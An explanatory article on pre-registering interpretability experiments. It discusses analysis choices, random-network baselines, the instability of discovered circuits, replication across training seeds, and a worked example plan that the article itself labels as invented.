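# Pre-registering interpretability experiments, and amending the hypotheses after a design review

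## What is pre-registration, and what is an interpretability experiment?

Pre-registration means writing down what a study will test, how, and what will count as success, in a dated document, before the data exist or before anyone involved has seen them. Researchers in medicine and psychology adopted it to keep themselves from fitting hypotheses to results they already knew. Interpretability is a much younger field. Its researchers study a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, to explain how the network gets from input to output.

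### The vocabulary of a plan

A pre-registration sets out hypotheses, methods and decision rules in advance. A decision rule assigns a verdict to each possible result. Suppose a team suspects that one component of an image classifier detects wheels. Its hypothesis is that switching the component off will reduce accuracy more on cars than on cats. Its methods specify which 1,000 photographs to use and what "switching off" means. Its decision rule might be that the hypothesis is supported if accuracy drops at least five percentage points more on cars than on cats, refuted if the gap is under one point, and undecided if the gap is anywhere in between.

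Once the team has frozen this document, so that nobody can change it without leaving a trace, the test it describes is confirmatory, because the rule came before the data. An exploratory analysis is one the team chooses freely while looking at data, to find hypotheses. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, stress that exploration needs no pre-registration, since its purpose is to get a sense of what is possible. A pattern in one batch of photographs can supply the hypothesis for the next batch, but it can't also count as a successful test on the first, because there the hypothesis was post hoc, meaning that the team chose it after seeing the results.

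P-hacking is trying analyses until one gives a significant result. By convention, a result is "significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time, but that figure holds only for a single analysis. Fourteen independent analyses of pure noise have about a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of yielding at least one "significant" result. HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known) is presenting a hypothesis formed after the results as if it had come first. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) describes both practices in machine learning. A team searches over training settings until the result it wanted appears, or it tries several ideas against a benchmark and writes up only the most promising. The date on the plan matters because a reader of the finished paper usually can't tell whether the hypothesis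 was a real prediction.

A design review is criticism of a planned experiment before its confirmatory run, from colleagues, referees or language models. For example, a colleague of the wheel-detector team might point out that the car photographs are brighter than the cat photographs. If the team then writes a dated change to the plan to match the brightness, without having seen the data that the change governs, that change is an amendment. If the team finds the problem after the run and corrects for it in the analysis, the correction is a deviation, a departure from the plan that no earlier amendment covers. The fifty photographs the team ran a week earlier to debug its code are pilot data. The 1,000 test photographs are sealed data if the team keeps them unopened until the plan is frozen and then opens them once.

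In a registered report, before the results exist, a journal's referees review the question and methods, and the journal accepts the paper in principle. The authors can then publish a null result as easily as a positive one. After the experiment, a second review checks that the authors kept to the plan.

### From drug trials to machine learning

Clinical trial registries came first, and their purpose was narrower. A 1997 US law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, the first online registry. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline for failing to disclose trials that suggested some antidepressants might be harmful. Soon afterwards an international committee of medical journal editors announced that from July 2005 its journals would consider only registered trials. Because a registry entry need not contain an analysis plan, registration helps outsiders notice when a trial's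 results were never published, but does little about sponsors who run several analyses and publish only the most favorable one.

Psychologists lost confidence in their own literature in the early 2010s, and they too needed protection against flexible analysis. They began to post hypotheses and analysis plans on sites such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted, which timestamp each document. The journal *Cortex* introduced registered reports in 2013. An article in the *European Journal of Parapsychology* had proposed the idea in 1975, saying that no experimenter should begin until an editor had promised to publish the outcome, whatever it was.

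Machine-learning researchers had a different complaint, about benchmarks. *The pre-registration experiment*, the statement of a 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, argues that researchers leave out ideas that failed because papers earn acceptance by beating the best score so far, and that other groups then waste effort repeating those ideas. The organisers therefore asked for papers without results. Authors submitted a protocol, referees judged the argument and the design, and the experiments followed after acceptance. The organisers called this pre-registration, but in the terms above it was a registered report.

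The workshop followed a small trial in computer vision in 2019. *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, by Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, collects 23 papers from the workshop, on subjects such as hand poses, video generation and active learning. Hardly any concerned the inside of a network; the closest was a study of sparsely populated regions in the internal space of certain language models. For the second edition, in December 2021, the call for papers, NeurIPS's *Pre-registration in a nutshell* (2021), limited proposals to five pages and recommended at most four more for the later experiments. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, in *The pre-registration workshop*, mention several requests to repeat the event, and their programme included a panel where the 2020 authors discussed how it had gone for them. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists only those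 two editions, under *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*.

Research on language technology had even less of a tradition of pre-registration. When van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the field's main archive, they found four papers that mentioned pre-registration, two of which shared their own. They drafted lists of questions for different kinds of study, including one for error analysis, in which researchers read through a system's mistakes. Researchers using that list state beforehand which mistakes they expect to find. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position, since they nearly always have a guess about what they will find before they look inside a network.

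### Five kinds of experiment, on one small network

A single network can illustrate the main methods. In 2023 Alex Turner, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to move a mouse through mazes to some cheese. During training the cheese was always in the top-right region of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right regardless. About halfway through its layers, the network has 128 "channels", each a 16×16 grid of activations whose cells correspond roughly to positions in the maze.

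**A probe** is a simple model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. To build one here, a researcher records one layer's activations on a few thousand mazes, fits a linear model that predicts the coordinates of the cheese from them, and tests it on mazes not used in the fit. High accuracy is evidence that the information is present at that layer and easy to extract. It doesn't show that the network uses the information, because later layers might ignore it.

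**An ablation** removes a component to see what changes. Grietzer set channel 55 to zero and looked at dozens of mazes. The mouse's preference for the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and nothing else about its behaviour seemed to change. So the channel contributes to cheese-seeking on these inputs, but the size of the effect may not reflect how much. Ten other channels also visibly track the cheese and may have compensated for the missing one, making the effect smaller. The effect could also be inflated if the later layers never received an all-zero channel in training, because some of the damage may then come from the unfamiliar input.

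**Activation patching** avoids part of that problem by replacing activations in one run with those from another run of the same network. The team overwrote the activations of the eleven cheese-tracking channels with values from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should affect the mouse's moves when the cheese is in different places in the two mazes, but not when it is in the same place. Averaged over 30 mazes, the probabilities of the mouse's moves shifted by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when it was in different places. For eleven channels picked at random from the rest, the shifts were 0.60% and 0.54%. Patching supports the claim that the difference between these two inputs affects the output through these components, but a different pair of inputs may give a different result.

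**Steering** pushes activations along a chosen direction to change the output. In a study of a network that moves a mouse through mazes, the team ran each maze with and without the cheese, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. (If a layer had only two activations, 1 and 3 with the cheese and 0 and 2 without it, the "cheese vector" would be 1 and 1.) They then subtracted this vector at every step. At the fork where the path to the cheese leaves the path to the corner, the median probability of choosing the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03 across a hundred mazes. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent instead, so the effect depended on the vector's direction as well as the disturbance. Adding the vector did almost nothing, which contradicted the team's initial idea that it represented a general motivation to seek cheese. A steering result shows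 that pushing activations along a direction is enough to change behaviour, but not what that direction represents in the rest of the network.

*StefanHex's Shortform* explains why a probe and a steering vector for the same concept can point in different directions. The activations for true and for false statements form two clouds of points. Steering uses the direction δ from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. A probe uses the direction that best separates the clouds, which is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ when they have the same shape, where Σ (the covariance) describes how the points in each cloud spread. For example, suppose δ is (1, 0) and an unrelated feature stretches both clouds along the diagonal (1, 1), with a variance of 9 along it and 1 across it. The best probe then points along (5, −4), about 39 degrees away from δ. If a plan registers "the truth direction" without saying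 how the team will compute it, the team can still choose between the two.

**A circuit claim**, the most ambitious of the five, is a claim about which components produce a behaviour and how they connect. The maze team drew a diagram in which the position of the cheese determines the eleven channels, the whole image feeds the other 117, and both groups together determine the move. Read strictly, the diagram implies that swapping in the eleven channels from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. The measured change was 0.88%, which was larger than the change from swapping the randomly chosen channels.

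The team thought the patching results, especially the visual ones, were pretty good evidence for the diagram, while Turner found the numbers somewhat weaker than he would have expected if it were true. Nobody had decided beforehand how far apart the two figures, 0.88 and 1.26, had to be to support the diagram, or how far above zero the smaller one could be. The team had also picked the eleven channels by eye. This is respectable exploratory work, and the team reported it candidly. A confirmatory version would need a decision rule that sets these limits.

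### Written predictions before registered tests

Turner's team wrote down predictions in advance, though not in that form. Throughout the project, its members individually recorded what they expected to find, to guard against hindsight bias. After finishing the first phase, and before publishing it, they posted a questionnaire so that outsiders could record predictions too, and promised to release the results whether or not they were impressive.

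Some of the questions were precise. One was how likely it was that a patch could cut the mouse's rate of reaching the cheese by 50, 70, 90 or 99% while reducing its arrivals in the top-right corner by no more than a quarter. Others depended on the team's later opinion, such as the probability that "we will conclude" that the network combines at least two sub-policies.

The habit of making predictions did reveal surprises. Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing whether the straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after accounting for walking distance. A regression on 8,000 mazes found that it did, as he had predicted. Another factor had the opposite sign to the one the team expected, and they reported being confused by it. But the regression had selected its four factors from every reasonable way of measuring three hunches, so nobody had fixed the analysis in advance,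 even though Turner had predicted the direction of one effect. He also admitted skipping the predictions before the project's most striking experiment, in which raising a single activation in channel 55 often drew the mouse to a chosen spot.

Turner also kept a dated log of his confidence. He gave 60% to the idea that simple vector arithmetic could quickly alter what a language model values, dropped to 35% on 4 March 2023 after some failures in the maze, and was at 65% on 9 March. In a follow-up post, he asked readers to predict the team's coming results on language models. All of this measures how well people understand a system, but it includes no rule for which results would count against a hypothesis, and the team could still change its methods from day to day.

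On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher and critic of the field's standards, published ten probabilities about another group's work, the next paper on sparse autoencoders from the AI company Anthropic. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature matches a recognisable concept. A question on the prediction-market site Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, reproduces the list. Casper gave 99% to experiments in which people look at what activates a feature and judge whether it seems coherent, 95% to edits with hand-picked features, and 80% to a hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task. He gave between 5% and 25% to each of the other seven items, most of which required a sparse autoencoder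 to do something practically useful or to beat a rival method.

When the paper appeared later that month, Casper judged that it had done the first three things and none of the rest. His scoring rule gave the paper 1 − p points for each item it accomplished and −p for each it didn't, where p was the probability he had given that item. The three successes added 0.26 points and the seven failures subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. He took this as a sign that the paper had fallen short of his expectations.

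The number is only weak evidence. The probabilities add up to 3.74 expected accomplishments, against an actual 3. If the ten items were independent, the standard deviation of that count would be about 1.02, so chance could easily produce a shortfall of 0.74 even if every one of his probabilities was right. The list still did very well as a forecast, since his probability for every item was on the correct side of 50%.

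Casper's list had a public date and explicit probabilities, which is more than most papers of the time had. Unlike a registered test, though, it was about what a paper would contain, so each probability combined the chance that Anthropic would try something with the chance that it would work. He gave one item 10% and wrote that someone should try it but that he didn't think Anthropic was working on it, so a miss on that item isn't evidence about sparse autoencoders. He also decided for himself whether the paper met each description, and at least one reader questioned his judgment that its steering examples were not a practical task.

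He later published a second list, about the next such paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that "the next paper" was a fragile criterion because it depends on how much work a team includes in one paper. The team member recommended predicting what would happen by a specific date instead.

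## Why fix predictions before looking inside a model?

The maze team wrote down what it expected to find but could still change how it analyzed the model. That freedom matters more when the team could have run many other analyses, and an interpretability researcher can often choose among thousands.

### The choices behind one result

GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use because it is small and well studied. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", it tends to continue with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, is a standard test case for finding circuits. Anyone who uses activation patching to find the parts of the network that produce this answer has to make at least nine decisions.

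| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, a larger model, a fine-tuned one, another training run of the same one |
| Prompts | which names and sentence patterns, how many, whether to drop those the model gets wrong |
| Layer | any one of 12, or all of them |
| Token position | the second "John", the last word, an average over the sentence |
| Component | attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between words), neurons, directions, connections |
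| Corruption method | replace activations with those from another prompt, with an average, with zeros, or add noise |
| Metric | the gap between the two names' scores, the probability of "Mary", the change in the whole output |
| Threshold | how large an effect has to be before a component counts |
| Baseline | chance, a random set of components, the same analysis of an untrained network |

A few options for each choice in an experiment can produce thousands of possible analyses. With one model, two sets of prompts, 12 layers, three positions, three kinds of component, four corruption methods, three metrics, two thresholds and two baselines, there are 2 × 12 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 10,368. Many of these would give similar answers, so they are not 10,368 independent chances of a false positive. But a researcher can still get one by trying a few dozen and keeping the best. Readers of the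 finished paper then see only one layer, one metric and one threshold, each with a sensible justification.

Researchers make some choices so early that they hardly notice them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a researcher must pick a kind of component before any analysis can start, and that looking at single neurons won't reveal much if the network stores information along directions that span many of them. Researchers make other choices when they select their materials. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) studied what language models do when a comment or function name contradicts the code around it. They wrote 45 sets of short Python snippets and patched four models at every layer and token. They kept a pair of snippets only if it produced a conflict for at least one of the four models.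 This rule is reasonable and they disclose it, but it means the effects they measured don't show how strong such conflicts are in ordinary code.

The choice of metric or corruption method can by itself change an experiment's result. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn that switching from a model's raw scores to its probabilities can change how the components rank in importance. They also warn that some corruptions create spurious effects by pushing activations to values the network never normally produces.

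A tenth choice is whether to measure an effect or estimate it. Exact patching needs separate runs for every component, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output. If the output is a² and the patch moves a from 1 to 2, the true change is 3, but the estimate from the slope at 1 is 2. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of this error to the layers after the patched component and proposed a correction for curvature, which adds the missing 1 in this example. Researchers usually reserve exact patching for a short list of components, and a component whose effect is badly misestimated may be left off that list.

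### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the then standard analysis, they found places in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, a Google language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The experimenters fed this network 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. They took the main directions of variation in each layer and correlated each one with whether the review was positive. Some of these correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment of unseen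 sentences with better-than-chance accuracy.

The correlations, like the salmon result, come from running many tests, and a standard correction should remove them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it was real. Random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can presumably still detect words like "awful" or "wonderful". It would be a mistake to conclude from the probe's success that the network computes sentiment.

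The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and see how often they do as well as the trained one. With B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1),

so 100 copies allow a p-value as low as 1/101, or about 0.0099. The experimenters applied this to three kinds of probe. For sentiment, using 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies, although the later layers leaned that way. For parts of speech, using 500 sentences, only the middle layers stayed significantly above the copies.

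The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, in the model Pythia-160m. This time the experimenters kept the learned representations of individual words in the copies and randomised only the layers above. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered that to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers accounted for clearly more than the random ones. The results therefore supported a weaker version of the claim that the model builds up spatial information.

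For sentiment, one baseline led to "a large effect in every layer" and the other to no finding. A researcher who saw both comparisons before choosing one could report either result and defend it.

These experiments cover only probes on fairly small models. For other methods, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* relies on earlier work, including reports that sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in untrained language models and that circuit searches find explanations for random networks.

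### Circuits that change with the sample and the settings

In trained networks, the more common problem is having too many explanations to choose from. Automated circuit discovery gives every connection between components an importance score, averages the scores over a set of prompts, and keeps the most important connections. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard's *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (ICML 2026) treats the resulting circuit as an estimate, like a poll result, and measures how much it changes when the sample of prompts changes.

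Exact scores take two runs of the model per connection per prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so 100 prompts would need about 6.5 million runs. Most studies therefore use approximations. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores on this model, a typical connection's score varied between prompts by about half its average. With the most common approximation, the variation was often larger than the average.

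They then tested whole circuits by making 100 new datasets, each drawn at random from the original prompts with repeats allowed, and rerunning the entire discovery procedure on each. They did this for three tasks (indirect objects, verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year) on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 20 connections each that share 15 score 15/25, or 0.6.

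Average agreement was 0.56, below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task they list for this test, seven scored between 0.33 and 0.69. The eighth scored 1.00, but that circuit has only one connection. Agreement was higher when they generated new prompts (0.79) or paraphrased the old ones (0.80), which they take as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the list of connections.

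The method's settings mattered even more. On the year task, they ran seven configurations of the method on the instruction-tuned Llama and compared each result with the most typical of the seven, a circuit of 28 connections. One configuration returned a circuit of ten connections, only three of which were also in the typical circuit (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so a researcher could not have chosen between them on accuracy.

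The circuits do have some structure in common. Across 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small, found under many settings, only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared, and the most common one was in 91.5% of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues also tested only one family of approximations, and their measure counts losing a trivial connection as heavily as losing a vital one. There could be a stable core that their results don't show.

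Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested combinations of the choices on the indirect-object task. Mahale, the preprint's only author, registered the plan in the project's own repository. The grid combined seven ways of scoring connections, 22 pairings of removal and corruption method, two prompt variants and five samples of prompts, for a total of 1,540 discovery runs. Applying four metrics and three thresholds to each run gave 18,480 analyses. Every option came from published code. One scoring method crashed every time, leaving 15,840 analyses, of which 7,561 returned a circuit.

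A fixed program then translated each circuit into a statement about which layers were responsible and how widely the circuit was spread, judged by the number of components it touched. Two analyses picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. About 48% placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 44% in the late ones. Fixing the metric reduced the disagreement to 59%. When Mahale compared only the layers, and only between circuits of equal size, it fell to 27%. The 27% is probably the fairest figure, since large and small circuits were bound to get different descriptions. At equal size, the discovered circuits also agreed with each other more than random sets of connections did, so they carry some information. These results come from one model and one task.

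Different circuits might still do the same computation, which would make the disagreement harmless. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They matched on 60% of prompts, but their success rates alone would produce nearly that much agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. This is evidence that the circuits do different computations, though perhaps weaker than it seems, because a third of the circuits had only ten connections. Circuits that small got only about half the prompts right, so there is no reason to expect them to share a mechanism. However, kappa also stayed below 0.05 among larger circuits.

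Lan and colleagues describe a similar disagreement between two peer-reviewed studies. Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024 gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that both explanations were partly right, but that the studies' results couldn't be compared directly because their experimental methods differed. Lan and colleagues give no figures for the disagreement, and a single case can't show how common the problem is. Pre-registration would have let readers see which methods each of the first two teams had chosen before seeing its results, though it would not have made the teams agree.

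### Cheap runs, and what counts as a replication

An interpretability researcher can often try a different analysis on fresh data within a few hours, while a psychologist would have to recruit more people. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined 576 versions of Pythia on a 2022 laptop, covering four model sizes, nine training runs of each size, and 16 points in each run. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, offers a tool that lets researchers write an intervention once and apply it to more than 50 models. Ordinary debugging can produce hundreds of runs before the one reported in a paper, without anybody meaning to cheat.

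Rerunning an experiment on a fixed model adds almost no new evidence, because the same weights, prompts and settings give the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences between machines. An exact match shows that the code works and produced the reported figure. To get new evidence, researchers have to vary the prompts, the training seed (the number that sets a network's random starting weights) or the whole model, and their conclusion applies only across what they varied. For example, testing a thousand new prompts supports a claim about how this network handles such prompts, but doesn't show whether another network trained the same way would handle them similarly.

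Testing many prompts on a single network can make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose the effect of removing a component varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, and between prompts with a standard deviation of 30. A team that runs 900 prompts through one network gets a standard error of 30/√900 = 1 point for that network. As an estimate for all networks trained this way, the result has a standard error of √(10² + 1²), or about 10 points. If the team instead runs a separate set of 100 prompts through each of nine networks, the total is still 900 runs, but the standard error falls to √(10²/9 + 30²/900), or about 3.5 points.

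*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats each training run as one replicate, and several saved copies from the same run as repeated measurements of that run. Interpretability researchers could copy this rule, although the paper is not about interpretability.

How much a change of seed matters depends on the claim. Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding word. In all four sizes of Pythia, these heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, and a single curve based on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly they attended to that word. Their location was much less predictable, and in the smallest model they appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not test whether the network relies on them. *Start Making Sense(s)*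 (2025) reports the same pattern for heads involved in resolving ambiguous words. Performance developed very similarly across seeds of the smallest Pythia, but the layer containing the key heads varied. A registered prediction that names a layer could therefore fail on the next seed even if a prediction about timing would have held.

Large-scale structure may be more dependable. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how a small network's components respond to different kinds of text, and the map's overall layout recurred in four training seeds.

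*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) declares a replication across seeds in advance, which few teams do. Its detector is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model. The experimenters retrained the detector with three new seeds, changed nothing else, and repeated two declared tests on the same 600 days of user activity. A seed counted as a replication only if the first test was supported and both predictions in the second held on both metrics. One of the three passed. The failures were partial, because three of the first test's predictions held in every seed, but an explanation based on the original detector alone would have seemed better supported than it was. Since all the detectors started from the same base model, the results would have supported a claim only about retraining that model, even if all three seeds had passed.

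Results can depend on the training recipe as well as the seed. Researchers sometimes build "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a known quirk, to test whether interpretability methods can detect it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the training recipe strongly affects how legible the quirk is. An interpretability method may therefore succeed on one such model because of the recipe used to train it.

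### Held-out data and causal interventions

Machine-learning researchers could reply that they already guard against this by testing on data they did not use for fitting. Interpretability researchers can also intervene on a network to see what happens, which a psychologist can't do with a brain.

Held-out data protects against explanations that fit the quirks of particular prompts. If a team picks the best of twelve layers on one batch, a fresh batch will show how much of the advantage was luck. The protection weakens each time the team looks at the held-out score and revises something, because the choice then depends partly on the data meant to check it. Held-out data also can't catch an error that affects both batches equally. The probe on BERT with random weights was scored on sentences it had not trained on and still did better than chance. Testing it on more film reviews would not have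 revealed that the network was untrained.

Interventions address a different mistake, assuming that a network uses some information merely because it contains it. They work less well when the network has more than one way to do something. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Suppose a researcher keeps A and sets B to zero. The output still equals X every time, so A looks like a complete explanation. Keeping B and zeroing A works equally well, and so does keeping both. All three circuits get perfect scores, and preferring the smallest still leaves a tie between A and B.

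Other interventions distinguish the candidate circuits. If X is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both. The right interventions are obvious in a network this small, but researchers generally don't know beforehand which ones would separate the candidates in a large network, where backup routes may operate only on certain inputs.

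Scores from interventions can also be misleading. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied circuits found by four automated discovery methods on four language-model tasks. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on two measures. The first was faithfulness, which is how close the output distribution stays to the full model's when they replace everything outside the circuit. The second was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 separate prompts (or the correct answer, on the year task). Depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the separate prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

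The replacement method made a large difference. On the year task, using circuits that Geng and colleagues had made by editing a published one, the rate was 4.4% when the replacement activations came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. In the pairs where faithfulness gave the wrong ranking, the favoured circuit was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points with zeros. With activations from other prompts, the average loss was between 1.2 and 4.0 points across the four tasks, so many of those mistakes were near-ties. The second measure also depends on replacing activations, so it isn't an independent view of the mechanism. Still, a team that can try both replacement methods and report one can choose between rankings, and readers can't detect that choice from the held-out prompts or the intervention.

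A dated plan shows that a prediction came before the result, but it can't make a weak test strong. In the network with two copies of X, one team could register the prediction that A alone explains the output, and another could predict the same of B. If both teams planned to zero everything outside their circuit and compare outputs, both would succeed honestly on the first attempt. They would discover that both predictions were wrong only if at least one plan included forcing the component outside its circuit to 1 when X is 0.

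## What must the document fix?

A pre-registration limits only the choices it specifies. An interpretability experiment involves about a dozen such choices, which are easiest to see in a completed plan.

### An invented example: number at layer 7

This example and its figures are invented. A team is studying how a 12-layer language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The key near the cabinets", and "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys near the cabinets". While exploring the model on other sentences, the team found a direction in layer 7's activations that seems to carry the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural). If it does, replacing the singular prompt's value along that direction with the plural prompt's value should make "are" more likely.

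| Entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Claim and direction of effect | Swapping the value along the number direction weakens the model's preference for the agreeing verb, and does so more than equally long pushes in random directions |
| Smallest effect that counts | A standardised effect of 0.3 |
| Model and checkpoint | One 12-layer model, as saved at the end of training |
| Prompts | 80 test prompts, each with its own subject noun and a partner that differs only in the subject's number |
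| Exclusions | Skip a prompt if the unaltered model prefers the wrong verb on it or its partner, and take the next one from an ordered reserve of 40 |
| Direction, layer and position | Average activation for plural subjects minus the average for singular ones, from 500 other sentences; output of layer 7; last word before the verb |
| Intervention | Replace the activation's value along this direction with the partner's value |
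| Metric | Fall in the gap between the scores of the agreeing and the non-agreeing verb |
| Control | 20 random directions per prompt, with pushes of the same length; subtract their average effect |
| Sample size and test | All 80 prompts, one one-sided t-test at the 5% level, no earlier looks |
| Multiple tests | One primary test, so no correction; every other analysis is exploratory |
| Checks on the apparatus | Swapping a prompt with itself changes nothing; replacing the whole activation after layer 12 reproduces the partner's scores; 80 usable prompts remain |
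| Verdicts | One for every possible result |

### What each entry prevents

The team predicted a weaker preference for the right verb, so it can't later present a stronger one as a success. If the team had claimed only that layer 7 "is involved in" agreement, either result would have fit.

The document must set a minimum effect size because a large enough sample makes almost any difference statistically significant. A standardised effect is the average effect divided by its standard deviation across prompts. With 10,000 prompts, a standardised effect of 0.017 would pass a one-sided 5% test, and a team with no registered minimum could report it as a discovery. But the average effect needed to reach the minimum of 0.3 depends on how varied the prompts are. If the standard deviation is 3 points of score, the average must be at least 0.9 points. With 80 nearly identical prompts, the standard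 deviation might be only 0.1 points, and an average of 0.03 points would be enough. A second minimum, set in raw points, would exclude such small effects.

Naming the checkpoint stops the team from trying several saved versions of the model and reporting the one where the swap works best. It also sets the scope of the claim, which here is a single trained network.

The document must fix the prompts and the rule for excluding them, because researchers may be tempted to find reasons for dropping prompts that came out badly. The exclusion rule in the example uses only the unaltered model's answers, so a prompt's result under the swap can't affect whether it stays. The document must also fix the partner inputs, because a different partner supplies a different value to swap in. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, comes with fixed partner inputs and a private test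 set.

A team has to look at some data before it can write sensible rules. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, describe a safe way to do this. They asked machine-learning students to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers, but first sent them a training set with the outcome columns shuffled. The students could see how each variable was distributed but not which ones went together. The layer-7 team could do something similar by running the unaltered model on prompts like the test prompts. This would show how often the model picks the right verb without revealing anything about the swap.

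If the swap at layer 7 fails, the team may want to try layers 6 and 8, or the subject noun instead of the last word. It may also want to recompute the direction, since a probe and a difference between two averages can give different directions. The plan rules these out as confirmatory tests. A team needs separate data to choose such details sensibly. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, chose their layers, direction and pass criteria on 1,000 cases and kept 2,253 others for the causal tests. A team that can't yet name a layer can register a procedure for choosing one, such as "the layer where a probe is most accurate on the 500 sentences". Hofman and colleagues expect researchers to learn with experience when to specify a process and when to specify its outcome.

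"Intervening on layer 7" could mean several operations. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, distinguishes between hard interventions, such as setting a neuron to zero, soft interventions, such as replacing the computation of a group of units with a simpler function, and patching, which includes the swap in the example. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses simple sums to show why swaps allow precise predictions. A program adds 1, 3 and 5 by first computing 1 + 3 = 4. When it adds 4, 5 and 6, the same step gives 9. Replacing the 4 in the first sum with this 9 must change the answer from 9 to 14. If a network adds in the same way, and a researcher has correctly located the intermediate value, swapping it should also give 14.

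A swap has the further advantage that nobody has to choose its strength. If h is the prompt's activation, h′ is the partner's, and v is the number direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h + [(h′ − h)·v] v,

so the partner determines the size of the push. In steering, the researcher sets the size, and without a registered value could keep raising it until the verb changed.

The document must also give a formula for the control. For each random direction r of length 1, the team computes h + |(h′ − h)·v| r, which moves h as far as the swap along v does. Swapping along r instead would be a much easier control to beat, because two activations usually differ very little along any one random direction. If each activation has 768 numbers and the two are 10 units apart, the typical difference along r is 10/√768, or about 0.36. If they differed by 4 units along the number direction, the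 swap along that direction would move h about eleven times as far as the control. For a claim about a probe, the team would want a different control, such as the randomised networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

Suppose that on one prompt the gap between the two verbs is 4.0 points, and that it falls to 1.5 after the swap and to an average of 3.6 after the random pushes. The swap reduces the gap by 2.5 points and the random pushes reduce it by 0.4, so the registered effect is 2.1 points. If the team had counted how often the higher-scoring verb changes, this prompt would be a failure, because the original verb still scores higher. Hofman and colleagues give a real example from research on how far social-media posts spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts do. A model that predicts the number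 of re-posts on unfiltered data explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who saw both figures could publish only one of them.

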